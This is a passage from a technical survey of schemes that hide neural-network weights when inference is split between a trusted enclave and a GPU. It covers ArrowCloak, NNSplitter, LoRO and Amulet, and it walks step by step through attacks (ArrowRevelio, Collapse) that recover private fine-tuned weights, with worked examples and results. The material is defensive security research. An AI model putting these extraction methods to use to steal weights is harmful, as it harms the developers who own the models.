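Protection was weaker than average in some cases. The surrogate of BERT-Base on film reviews was 18 percentage points above the black-box level, and that of ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 was 17 points above. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the average was 1.01 times the black-box level. Giving the attacker more data, up to half the size of the original training set, did not widen the average gap between ArrowCloak and a fully hidden model.

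Like the tests of the earlier schemes, these tests did not include an attacker who knows which defense the model owner uses and adapts to it. The simulated attacker used ArrowMatch, which compares single columns and has no step for removing a shared vector. The results therefore show only that ArrowCloak stops the attack it was designed to stop.

### Running times on an SGX machine

Wang and colleagues timed ArrowCloak on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor, which supports SGX, and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. The table gives milliseconds per input. GPT2-Base and BERT-Base share a column because they have the same block structure. Slalom does not obfuscate the weights, so its times serve as a baseline for offloading.

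| Design | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base and BERT-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in SGX | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

Wang and colleagues found that ArrowCloak was on average 2.83 times faster than running the whole model in SGX. The speedup was greater for GPT2-XL (3.64 times) than for ViT-Base (2.40 times) because larger matrices give the GPU more work to take over. ArrowCloak took 46% longer than Slalom.

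GPU computation took only 16.31% of ArrowCloak's running time, so a faster graphics card could save at most about a sixth. Moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 19.83%, and computing the nonlinear functions in the TEE took 23.16%. Recovering the true outputs from the disguised ones took the most time, 40.70%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the long recovery to the product Xv, but their other measurements suggest that Xv is only part of the reason. ArrowCloak took just 6% to 8% longer than ShadowNet, which doesn't need this product. TSQP only multiplies its outputs by a stored scale, and its times are within 2% of Slalom's. Much of the recovery time probably goes into steps that ArrowCloak and ShadowNet share, such as putting the outputs back in order. Zhou and colleagues treat this reordering as a memory copy with no arithmetic, so a count of operations omits it even though it takes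 time.

GPT2-XL still took 6.4 seconds per input. ArrowCloak also uses Slalom's one-time pad to hide the activations. Wang and colleagues treat preparing the pads as offline work, so these times don't include it.

### Learning with Errors and the claim of hardness

Tests can only show that known attacks fail. For a stronger guarantee, Wang and colleagues turned to Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve and that many encryption schemes are based on.

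LWE is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small error. The arithmetic is modulo some number, such as 97. Suppose the secret is (3, 8) and one equation has the coefficients 10 and 20. The true result is 10·3 + 20·8 = 190, or 93 modulo 97. The attacker sees the coefficients and the result 94, which contains an error of 1.

Without errors, two independent equations would be enough to find both numbers. With errors, the usual method of solving them breaks down, since it multiplies equations and adds them together. The errors grow at each step until they could be anything from 0 to 96. For a whole matrix of secrets, the problem has the form

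B = AS + E (modulo a prime)

where A and B are public, S is secret and E contains the small errors.

Wang and colleagues wrote ArrowCloak's disguise as a single matrix H, so that W_obf = WH, and arranged the weights in the same form. Here W_pub is the public checkpoint's matrix:

W_pub = W_obf·H⁻¹ + (W_pub − W)

| Part of the LWE problem | Counterpart in ArrowCloak |
|---|---|
| Public results B | Weights of the public checkpoint |
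| Public coefficients A | Disguised weights on the GPU |
| Secret S | Inverse of the disguise |
| Errors E | Difference between the public and private weights |

They then multiplied each matrix by a power of two and rounded it to whole numbers. Their version of LWE requires errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 2√n, or about 55 for a width n of 768. They checked the differences that fine-tuning had made and reported that every model met both conditions. They concluded that recovering the weights is an LWE problem and therefore hard.

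### Three gaps in the argument

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* gives three reasons why this conclusion does not follow. One is that the proof runs in the wrong direction. To show that breaking ArrowCloak is at least as hard as solving LWE, Wang and colleagues needed to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem. A program that breaks ArrowCloak could then also solve LWE, which cryptographers believe is impossible in practice. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like LWE. This does not show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because an easy problem can have the same form as a hard one. For example, factoring 15 is easy even though factoring large numbers is hard.

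The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong. Multiplying two matrices by the same factor Δ multiplies their product by Δ², while the other terms in the equation grow only by Δ. For example, if Δ is 4, scaling each number in 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 gives 2 · 12 = 24 on the left but 6 on the right. Taking remainders modulo a prime does not repair the equation. A correct conversion would have to divide the product by Δ and track the rounding errors, but the published argument omits both steps.

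The remaining gap between ArrowCloak and standard LWE is in how the matrices are generated. In standard LWE, the coefficients A are uniformly random and the errors E are independent of them. In ArrowCloak, A is a disguised version of the private weights and E is the difference between those weights and the public ones, so both depend on the same matrix. The secret S also has more structure than a general random matrix. For n = 768, the column order and three lists of 768 numbers each (k, p and q) determine all 589,824 of its entries. Wang and colleagues tested only the distribution of E, which does not show how E relates to A and S.

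Most layers of some models fail even that test. In a repeat on six fine-tuned models, the differences passed the normality check in all 73 protected layers of BERT and 39 of 48 layers of GPT-2, but in only 1 of 48 layers of an image classifier and none of the 128 layers of either of two image generators. Every layer met the standard deviation condition, but that is easy to do because multiplying the weights by a larger power of two increases the standard deviation by the same factor.

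Chiang and colleagues had already criticized the LWE argument on July 31, 2026, in Appendix F of their paper on MOSAIC, a newer offloading design. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* credits them with observing that replacing the difference made by fine-tuning with fresh, independent normal noise produces a result that can be told apart from the original, so the difference does not behave like the random errors that LWE requires. Chiang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover the weights. The faulty proof does not show that an attacker could, since a scheme may be hard to break for reasons that nobody has proved.

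### Finding and removing the shared vector

ArrowRevelio answers it with a practical attack. The attacker needs the disguised weights from the GPU and the public checkpoint, but no queries to the victim model and no training data. For each protected matrix, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker finds the direction of v. After subtracting the average column from every disguised column, the attacker applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction is almost exactly that of v.
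2. The attacker projects this direction out, which means subtracting from each column the part that lies along v. This removes the masks from all the disguised columns at once, whatever their multiples were. The attacker does the same to the public columns so that the two sets remain comparable.
3. The attacker compares the directions of what is left and uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair every disguised column with a different public one. This reveals the secret order.
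4. The attacker fits the two remaining numbers for each column. These are the multiplier and the multiple of v that bring the public column closest to the disguised one. Subtracting that multiple of v and dividing by the multiplier gives an estimate of the private column.

As in ArrowMatch, the estimate comes from the disguised column, so it retains most of what the private training changed.

SVD can find v because v is much longer than the private columns. The released ArrowCloak program draws each kᵢ from the whole numbers 0 to 4, whose squares average 6. If the 768 columns of a matrix have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, v is about √(768·6), or 68, times as long as one of them. Each disguised column contains a different multiple of v, so the columns differ mainly in how much of v they contain. The private parts point in hundreds of different directions, so they do not add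 up along a single direction as the multiples of v do.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* proves that, under certain conditions, v stands out more clearly as the matrix gets wider, because the strength of everything else relative to the mask shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In tests on three models, this ratio was below 0.0006 in every layer, and the estimated direction was always within 0.032 degrees of the true one. Fine-tuning rotates a column by much more, about two degrees.

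A shorter v would be harder to find, but it would also turn the columns less, which would help ArrowMatch. The published tests of ArrowRevelio vary the number of mask vectors but not their length, so they do not show whether an intermediate length could resist both attacks.

Replacing the keys does not help against ArrowRevelio, because the attacker needs only one disguised version of each matrix and can attack any new version in the same way.

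### The attack on the three-dimensional example

The public columns in the example are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the attacker sees (6, 0.2, 4) and (7.05, 0.5, 7) on the GPU. Two columns are too few for SVD to find v accurately, so suppose the attacker has found the direction of (1, 0, 1) from a larger matrix that contains these columns.

To project v out of (6, 0.2, 4), the attacker subtracts 5v, which leaves (1, 0.2, −1). This remainder is at right angles to v, since 1·1 + 0.2·0 − 1·1 = 0. For (7.05, 0.5, 7), the attacker subtracts 7.025v and gets (0.025, 0.5, −0.025). The first public column becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the second does not change because it has no part along v. The cosine distances before and after are as follows:

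| Disguised column | Distance to first public column | Distance to second public column | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0.2, 4), before | 0.168 | 0.972 | First |
| (7.05, 0.5, 7), before | 0.291 | 0.950 | First (wrong) |
| (1, 0.2, −1), after | 0.010 | 0.860 | First |
| (0.025, 0.5, −0.025), after | 0.929 | 0.002 | Second |

Before the projection, both disguised columns are closest to the first public column because the mask has pulled both towards v, so ArrowMatch would put the second column in the wrong place. After the projection, each disguised column is clearly closest to its own public counterpart.

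The attacker then fits the numbers. For the first column, the best fit is

(6, 0.2, 4) ≈ 2·(1, 0, 0) + 4·(1, 0, 1)

with an error of 0.2 in the middle entry. Subtracting 4v from the disguised column and dividing by 2 gives (1, 0.1, 0), which is exactly the private column.

For the second column, the best fit has a multiplier of 0.5 and a multiple of 7.025, slightly more than the true value of 7. The attacker's estimate is (0.05, 1, −0.05), while the private column is (0.1, 1, 0). The difference, (0.05, 0, 0.05), lies along v. Fine-tuning had moved this column slightly in that direction, and the attacker cannot separate that movement from the mask. In a real matrix, the attacker fails to recover the private change in one direction out of hundreds.

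### Recovery on six models

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports tests of ArrowRevelio on six fine-tuned models, using the secret numbers that the released ArrowCloak program generates. The attacker recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column order. The table gives results for the four models with a measurable task. The last model marks growths in medical images, and its scores measure the overlap between the area it marks and the correct one.

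| Victim model and task | Order recovered | Victim's score | Recovered model's score | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, medical images (Kvasir-SEG) | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

Agreement is stronger evidence of theft than accuracy, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The recovered BERT gave a different answer from the victim on only about 1 in 200 film reviews. Its accuracy was 0.23 percentage points higher than the victim's, but a difference that small means little. When Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak on the same task, its surrogate reached only 73.51%, even after training on labelled examples.

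The two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 models fine-tuned with LoRA to generate jewellery and emoji, give weaker evidence. The attacker recovered their column order completely. But when the recovered and victim models generated images from the same prompts and random numbers, the structural similarity between their images was 0.61 for jewellery and 0.85 for emoji, where 1 means identical. In the published emoji examples, the main subject matches, but accessories and backgrounds differ. Small errors in the weights may build up over the many steps needed to generate an image.

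To test the LWE argument directly, the researchers built a private version of the image classifier by adding normally distributed differences to the public weights, so that all 48 layers passed the check for a normal distribution before rounding. The attacker still recovered 99.91% of the order. BERT's layers all met both of the conditions that Wang and colleagues had tested without this adjustment, and the attacker recovered its order without error.

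The complete attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds on a machine with a 16-core AMD server processor and an Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU. The slowest steps take time proportional to the cube of the matrix width, so a matrix of width 4,096 would take about 150 times as long as one of width 768. A model with a few hundred such matrices might then take a few hours. None of the six victims is a large model by 2026 standards, but the analysis of SVD gives no reason to think wider matrices are safer.

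The attack depends on having the right public checkpoint. An attacker who used a GPT-2 that other developers had trained independently recovered only 0.09% of the column order, about as much as by guessing, and the resulting model scored 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. This supports the view that a model with the same architecture but a different starting point is useless for matching columns. The attacker can also identify the right checkpoint by how clearly the columns match. With the right one, the best match for each column beat the next best by an average of 0.80 in cosine similarity, compared with 0.009 for the independent one.

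A model trained from scratch would therefore be safe from the matching step, but an attacker could still remove the mask. The SVD uses only the disguised weights, so the attacker could find v without any checkpoint and project it out. This would leave reordered and rescaled columns, each missing one direction. For such a model, ArrowCloak adds little protection beyond the simpler schemes it was meant to replace.

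### Adding more mask directions

The model owner could respond by using r secret vectors instead of one. Each column would then receive its own mixture of these vectors, and the attacker would have to find and remove all of them. Zhou and colleagues, whose Collapse attack also breaks ArrowCloak, describe this general form as a low-rank mask. The TEE multiplies the input by each of the r vectors and combines the results, so its work on the mask grows in proportion to r.

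The attacker does not need to know r, the number of mask directions, in advance. SVD ranks directions by how much the columns vary along them, and this variation drops sharply after the last mask direction. In tests on BERT-Base, the attacker counted the mask directions correctly in all 72 protected matrices for every value of r tested, from 2 to 512. Even with 512 directions, the variation dropped by at least a factor of 95.

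The table shows the results of the rest of the attack. The last column compares the number of arithmetic operations the TEE performs for the mask with the number it would need to run all 72 matrix products itself.

| Mask directions | Order recovered | Agreement with victim | TEE's work on the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
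| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Using more directions hardly affects the matching. BERT-Base has a width of 768, so even after the attacker projects out 512 directions, 256 remain for comparing columns, which is enough to identify nearly all of them.

The quality of the recovered weights falls as mask directions are added, because the attacker cannot separate the mask from private changes that lie in the same direction. The attacker effectively has to use the public checkpoint's values there, as in the second column of the example. With one mask direction, the attacker loses very little of the private changes, but with 512 the attacker loses them in two thirds of the space. The recovered model then agrees with the victim about as often as a coin toss would.

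An attacker who queries the model could probably do better than these figures. The tests used no training data, whereas ArrowMatch ends with a short round of training on labelled examples. With the column order and part of the private changes already recovered, the same training might restore some of what the mask still hides. The 48.05% comes from one attack without queries, so it does not establish that 512 directions would reduce every attacker to the black-box level.

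Using 512 directions takes too much computation in any case. The TEE does as much arithmetic to remove the mask as it would to compute the products itself, and it still has to exchange data with the GPU. Computing the products in the TEE would be simpler and would expose no weights.

Widening the model does not reduce the relative work of masking a given fraction of directions. For an n × n matrix, removing r mask directions takes about 2nr multiplications per token, compared with n² for the full product, a ratio of 2r/n. At any width, masking an eighth of the directions therefore takes a quarter of the work of the full product, and masking half of them (2,048 at a width of 4,096) takes as much work as the full product.

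## The Collapse attack on combined weight transformations

ArrowMatch defeats reordering and rescaling, and ArrowRevelio defeats a mask built from one shared vector. Each attack targets particular schemes, so a new combination of the same lightweight operations might resist both. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues wrote the known lightweight transformations as one general formula and devised an attack called Collapse on the formula itself.

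### Why a mask needs a pattern

A fully random mask R would hide a weight matrix W well, but computing the correction XR takes as many operations as computing XW, so offloading XW would save the TEE no work. The TEE cannot compute XR in advance, because X depends on what the user types. It cannot offload XR to the GPU either, because the device owner would then see R and could subtract it from the disguised weights.

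Such a mask also needs as much memory as the model. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the masks for a model with 7 billion weights would take up several gigabytes, far more than a typical device's secure memory can hold. They estimate that the resulting slowdown would be about a hundredfold.

Removing a mask takes less computation if the mask has a pattern that shortens the calculation of XR. Designers have used two such patterns, sparse and low-rank. A sparse mask S is almost entirely zeros, so for each token the TEE needs only one multiplication per non-zero entry. A low-rank mask L generalizes ArrowCloak's mask by using r secret vectors instead of one. The owner builds it from two narrow matrices, L = ABᵀ, each with n rows and r columns. For n = 4,096 and r = 2, removing it takes 16,384 multiplications per token, about a thousandth of the number needed for the full product.

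### NNSplitter: a few hundred altered weights

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a sparse mask designed to ruin a model by altering as few weights as possible. Altering 275 of the about 11 million weights in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy from 93.07% to 10%, which is chance level for ten categories. Altering 275 randomly selected weights reduced it only to 91.35%.

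The model owner prepares the mask as follows:

1. The owner picks a value c near the middle of the model's weights and allows changes only to weights within a tiny distance of it. For ResNet18, c was −0.0012 and the distance was 0.00008.
2. A program trained by reinforcement learning selects the filters, each of which produces one output channel, where changes do the most damage.
3. An optimizer finds the most harmful new values. It keeps them within 95% of the original range, so that the altered weights do not stand out by their size.

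The first step saves secure memory because the original values were all almost equal to c, so the TEE stores c once, along with the 275 positions. Restoring c instead of the exact values left the accuracy at 93.07%. When the model runs, the untrusted side computes each layer with the altered weights, and the TEE corrects the affected output channels.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested two attacks. Cutting off the largest weights never raised accuracy above 50%. Retraining another classifier, VGG-11, on 10% of the original training data raised its accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, well short of the original 92.39%. Neither attack involved comparing the altered weights with a public checkpoint, which would make a weight that had changed much more than its neighbours stand out.

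### LoRO: low-rank masks for every layer

LoRO uses a low-rank mask that changes every weight, so no small set of weights stands out. To save memory, it builds the masks for all layers from a small shared set of factors. According to Xiong and colleagues, this reduces the secure memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. The scheme needs no retraining and does not reduce the model's accuracy.

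In the LoRO tests, protected inference took 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference, compared with 112 times for running the whole model in the TEE. The simulated attacker's surrogate models averaged 0.94 times the black-box level. The attacker used the method that Xiong and colleagues had developed against earlier schemes. That method does not look for directions that many columns share, which are the weakness of a low-rank mask.

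### One formula for the cheap schemes

Zhou and colleagues showed that any cheap combination of sparse masks, low-rank masks, rescaling and reordering can take the form

W_obf = (W + S + L)DΠ

where D holds the column multipliers and Π is the secret column order. Seven published schemes use some of these parts and leave out the rest:

| Scheme | Parts used | Key refresh |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | S | No |
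| Magnitude | S | No |
| LoRO | L | Yes |
| TransLinkGuard | Π | No |
| SOTER | D | Yes |
| TSQP | D | No |
| ArrowCloak | L, D and Π | Yes |

The proof uses a few rules for rewriting a long chain of operations as a short one:

- Two reorderings in a row amount to one reordering, and two rescalings to one rescaling.
- Reordering and then rescaling gives the same result as rescaling first with the multipliers in a different order: ΠD = D′Π. For example, swapping two columns and then multiplying them by 2 and 0.5 is the same as multiplying them by 0.5 and 2 and then swapping them.
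- Rescaling or reordering a masked matrix also rescales or reorders the mask, which keeps its pattern: (W + L)D = WD + LD, and LD is still low-rank. The same holds for S.
- Two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask, whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. Two sparse masks add up to another sparse mask.

Suppose an owner rescales the columns, adds a low-rank mask L₁, reorders the result and adds a second mask L₂. The rules give

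(WD + L₁)Π + L₂ = WDΠ + (L₁Π + L₂) = (W + L)DΠ

with L = (L₁Π + L₂)(DΠ)⁻¹. The two masks have become one, and an attacker who can handle the general form does not need to know in which order the owner applied the operations. Longer chains therefore add little. They can raise the rank of L or the number of non-zero entries in S, but both also add to the TEE's work.

The theorem shows only that the formula can express every combination of these four operations that takes little compute. Whether the formula is safe depends on the attack and its results. The theorem also covers only the weight matrix, not other parts of a design, such as TSQP's special training or the way TransLinkGuard passes reordered activations between blocks.

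The formula does not cover several kinds of disguise. It leaves out GroupCover because it has no operation that mixes columns. Zhou and colleagues suspect that GroupCover is weak in another way. It groups columns by the distance between them, and fine-tuning moves columns so little that an attacker might guess the groups from the public checkpoint. The formula also leaves out ShadowNet, because ShadowNet gives the GPU part of the information about its masks. A scheme that changes both the rows and columns of the same matrix would need a more general formula, since this one transforms a matrix from one side only.

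### What the four operations leave visible

Collapse works because none of the operations hides a whole column:

| Operation | Effect on a private column | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Moves the column and changes its length | Its direction |
| Sparse mask | Changes a few of its entries | All the other entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds a vector from an r-dimensional space | The part at right angles to that space |

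A sparse mask that alters 0.002% of the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes about 340 entries, so more than nine in ten columns contain no altered entries. A low-rank mask of rank 2 affects only two of each column's 4,096 dimensions.

ArrowRevelio already exploits the gap in the low-rank mask, but it cannot recover the private weights along the mask's own directions. Collapse recovers them by comparing several disguised versions of the same matrix.

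### How key refresh supplies the comparison

The attacker gets these versions from key refresh, which is meant to stop attackers from building up knowledge about one fixed secret. Fresh secrets do matter for the one-time pads that hide activations, as the attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* showed. But each pad hides a new activation, whereas a new weight mask hides the same weights again. The device owner can record every version that reaches the GPU:

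version t = (W + S + Lₜ)DₜΠₜ

Every version of the transformed weights is made from the same private matrix W, and the versions differ only in the transformation that hides it. Collapse needs four versions, which the attacker has after three key refreshes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can make a model easier to steal.

They assume that the sparse mask S stays the same, as in NNSplitter. Refreshing S as well would not necessarily help. In an appendix they outline an attack for that case, but give no measurements. The attacker repeats the comparisons on small random sets of rows. A set that contains an altered entry gives an abnormal result, and after many repetitions these results reveal the altered positions.

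If the owner stopped refreshing the keys, Collapse would not have the multiple versions it needs, but ArrowRevelio needs only one. Collapse also needs only one version against schemes without a low-rank mask, such as NNSplitter or TransLinkGuard, because they have no shared mask to remove.

### Stage 1: lining up the columns

Each version has its own column order, so the attacker must first match the columns of one version to those of another. The test for a match uses the rank of a set of columns, which is the number of them that are linearly independent.

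Suppose the masks have rank 2 and the attacker puts 32 columns from one version next to 32 from another. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, all 64 are linear combinations of those 32 columns and four mask vectors, two from each version, so the rank is 36. If the sets share only 31 private columns, there are 33 distinct private columns and the rank is 37. Rescaling and reordering the columns do not change the rank, so the attacker can use it to work out how many private columns the two sets share.

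From these counts, the attacker works out the full matching:

1. The attacker draws a random set of columns from each version. For BERT-Base, with 768 columns, two sets of 80 share about eight on average. The attacker then swaps columns in the second set one at a time, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until both sets contain the same 80.
2. To pair the columns within the sets, the attacker removes one from each. If the remaining 79 still match, the two removed columns disguise the same private column.
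3. The attacker adds one new column to each set and checks whether the sets still match. If so, the new columns are a pair. Repeating this pairs all the rest.

The last step needs the most tests. For BERT-Base it takes at most about 237,000 rank calculations per pair of versions, and the number grows with the square of the width.

### Stage 2: removing the low-rank mask

The attacker now has four versions with their columns in the same order and groups them into two pairs. From the first pair, the attacker takes two separate blocks of columns. The blocks contain different private columns but the same mask directions, so the directions common to both blocks are those of the masks. The attacker finds the second pair's mask directions in the same way.

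To recover the private column, the attacker compares its disguised forms in the two pairs. The three-dimensional example that ArrowRevelio could not solve exactly shows why this works. The private column (0.1, 1, 0) reached the GPU as (7.05, 0.5, 7), with a multiplier of 0.5 and a mask of 7·(1, 0, 1). Suppose that after a refresh the multiplier is 2 and the mask is 3·(0, 1, 1), so the GPU receives (0.2, 5, 3). To keep the example small, assume that the attacker already knows the direction of each mask. The attacker then looks for three numbers that satisfy

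(7.05, 0.5, 7) − γ·(0.2, 5, 3) = α·(1, 0, 1) − β·(0, 1, 1)

The correct value of γ cancels the private column on the left, leaving only the masks. The three equations, one for each entry, have only one solution, γ = 0.25, α = 7 and β = 0.75. Subtracting 7·(1, 0, 1) from the first version leaves (0.05, 0.5, 0), which is exactly half the private column. ArrowRevelio, with one version and the public checkpoint, got only as close as (0.05, 1, −0.05).

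In a real matrix, the attacker solves for 4r + 1 unknowns per column. With r = 2, there are nine unknowns, and for BERT-Base there are 768 equations.

A mask of high enough rank would stop this stage. Zhou and colleagues' method needs 6r independent directions, so it fails once the mask's rank r exceeds a sixth of the matrix's width. For a square matrix, a mask of that rank would require the TEE to do a third of the work of the full product. The method also needs each version to use new mask directions. If an owner changed the mask's coefficients but kept its directions, the private weights along those few directions would stay hidden, as they do from ArrowRevelio.

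### Stage 3: order, scale and altered entries

After the first two stages, the attacker has (W + S)D₀, with its columns in an order that is consistent across versions but still unknown. In the third stage, the attacker matches these columns to the public checkpoint's columns by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates each column's multiplier.

The attacker then looks for the sparse mask. After scaling, most entries differ from the public ones only by small changes from fine-tuning. The attacker marks the entries that differ most, allowing for rows and columns that vary more than others, and replaces the marked entries with the public values. The attacker then trains the assembled model on a small labelled dataset, again as in ArrowMatch.

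### Which stages need the public checkpoint

Only the third stage uses the public checkpoint. The first two compare disguised versions of the private weights with one another, so they would also work on a model trained from scratch.

How much that gives the attacker depends on the scheme. ArrowCloak also reorders and rescales the columns, so the order and multipliers would stay secret. LoRO does neither. Its disguised matrix is W + L, and removing L leaves W, without a public model or training data. An attacker could therefore use LoRO's refreshes to recover the complete weights of an LLM that a developer trained itself, provided each refresh drew new mask directions.

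This reduces the protection a developer gets from never publishing a related model, because an attacker can use the versions on the device as references for each other.

Zhou and colleagues did not run the attack on a model without a public checkpoint, but they measured the stages separately, and the results for the first two do not depend on the public model. On BERT-Base, over three runs against all four operations combined, the first stage matched 100% of the columns between versions. The second stage recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity. In the third, the attacker placed every column correctly and found 99.22% of the altered entries.

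### Results on four models

The main experiment covered ViT-Base, BERT-Base and two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. The models have between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned them on classification tasks, using ten model-task combinations, and attacked six forms of disguise. The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy for Collapse and for the naive attack, which trains the disguised weights as they are.

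| Protection | Naive attack | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four operations combined | 39.69% | 89.97% |

The average was 91.11% with exposed weights (the white-box level) and 62.51% at the black-box level. No surrogate fell more than three percentage points short of the white-box level. Combining all four operations lowered the average by less than one point compared with using any one scheme, so the extra work in the TEE added almost no protection.

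The result for LoRO is 1.45 times the black-box level, whereas its designers measured 0.94 times. For ArrowCloak, with BERT-Base on film reviews, the surrogate reached 92.58%, compared with 73.51% for ArrowMatch.

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less between schemes mean little. The experiment also tested only the transformation of the weight matrices, not the complete systems. Since the attack relies on what any observer of the GPU can record, the untested parts would make a difference only if they hid the disguised matrices. A more serious gap is that the experiment, like the earlier studies, covered only classification tasks and small models.

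### A repair that mixes columns and rows

All the leaks occur because each disguised column in the formula contains only one private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an operation that mixes columns in small groups, as GroupCover does with large ones. With groups of two, the TEE needs only two multiplications per output to undo the mixing, however wide the matrix is.

Take the two private columns (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) again. One possible mixture is the first plus twice the second, and the first plus three times the second:

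(1, 0.1) + 2·(0.1, 1) = (1.2, 2.1)

(1, 0.1) + 3·(0.1, 1) = (1.3, 3.1)

For the input X = (2, 3), the GPU returns 8.7 and 11.9. The TEE recovers the correct outputs by computing 11.9 − 8.7 = 3.2 and 3·8.7 − 2·11.9 = 2.3.

Column mixing alone would probably not stop an attacker who expected it. The columns of a real model are nearly at right angles, so a mixture of two still resembles both of their public counterparts and hardly any other column. The repair therefore mixes the rows as well. Rows correspond to the numbers in the input, so the TEE has to mix the input in a way that cancels the change to the rows. With M₁ for the row mixing and M₂ for the column mixing, the GPU receives

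XM₁ and M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂

When the GPU multiplies the transformed input and weights, M₁ and M₁⁻¹ cancel. The TEE then undoes M₂ and subtracts XS and XL, which leaves XW. In the example, applying the same mixture to the rows turns the input (2, 3) into (8, 11) and the private columns into (2.9, −1.9) and (−0.7, 0.8). The products are still 2.3 and 3.2, but the columns no longer look like (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using a new M₁ at each refresh also disrupts the rank test, because the columns of different versions no longer contain the same private vectors.

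Against the repaired scheme, Collapse surrogates averaged 62.23% over nine of the ten combinations. The black-box level for those nine was 62.40%, so on average the attacker gained nothing from the disguised weights.

The results varied widely around the average. The surrogate reached 66.94% for the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, almost 16 points above the black-box level, but only 53.40% for ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, 15 points below the black-box level. As with the naive attacks, a figure below the black-box level is a sign of a poor attack. An attacker who chose the better method in each case would average about 65.6%.

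Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse unchanged, with no step to undo the new mixing, and left an attack adapted to M₁ and M₂ to future work. They state that they claim no formal guarantee for the repair. ArrowCloak was in the same position when Wang and colleagues tested it with ArrowMatch. The mixing matrices also have little randomness for their size, since each row and column contains only two non-zero numbers. An adapted attacker would look for that pattern.

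The repair costs about as much as ArrowCloak. The table gives the time in milliseconds for one block of BERT-Base, on a prototype with SGX:

| Step | ArrowCloak | Four operations combined | With row and column mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | 67 | 62 | 139 |
| GPU computation | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Data transfer | 390 | 321 | 312 |
| Recovering the outputs | 461 | 467 | 447 |
| Total | 923 | 856 | 903 |

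The repaired scheme was slightly faster than ArrowCloak only because its data transfers took less time, which nothing in its design explains. Excluding transfers, it took about 11% longer, mainly because the TEE has to mix the inputs. The absolute times are high because the prototype runs Python inside the enclave and exchanges data with the GPU through network sockets. At 903 milliseconds per block, the 12 blocks of BERT-Base would take nearly 11 seconds.

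## Amulet, SLIM and MOSAIC, three newer offloading designs

Most of the schemes that researchers broke in 2025 and 2026 return to the TEE after nearly every linear layer, so their disguises have to be easy to undo. Amulet and SLIM keep values disguised through several layers in a row, so the TEE has less to undo. MOSAIC still corrects each product, but it adds random noise to its masks, so removing the masks should require solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

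### Amulet's masks pass from layer to layer

Amulet, published in December 2025, hides the weights from a device owner who controls everything outside the TEE and may submit any number of chosen inputs. It doesn't try to hide the inputs, which belong to the device owner anyway.

For each linear layer, the TEE draws two secret invertible matrices, Q₁ for the input side and Q₂ for the output side, with random entries between −1 and 1. It places the following matrix in ordinary memory:

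W_obf = Q₁⁻¹WQ₂

The input to the layer arrives as PXQ₁, where P is another secret matrix that mixes the rows of X. The GPU multiplies the two, and Q₁ cancels:

(PXQ₁)(Q₁⁻¹WQ₂) = PXWQ₂

The result carries the mask Q₂, and the next layer's weights begin with Q₂⁻¹, which cancels it. Because the TEE doesn't have to correct anything between layers, the masks can mix all of W's rows together and all of its columns together without adding computation on the GPU. GroupCover and the mixing repair by Zhou and colleagues have to mix columns only in groups to limit overhead.

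This example reuses the private matrix with columns (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), with the input (2, 3). For readability, it leaves out P and uses masks with whole-number entries. Q₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The GPU receives the disguised input (7, 5) and a disguised matrix with rows (0, −0.9) and (1.1, 3). It computes (5.5, 8.7), which is the correct output (2.3, 3.2) multiplied by Q₂.

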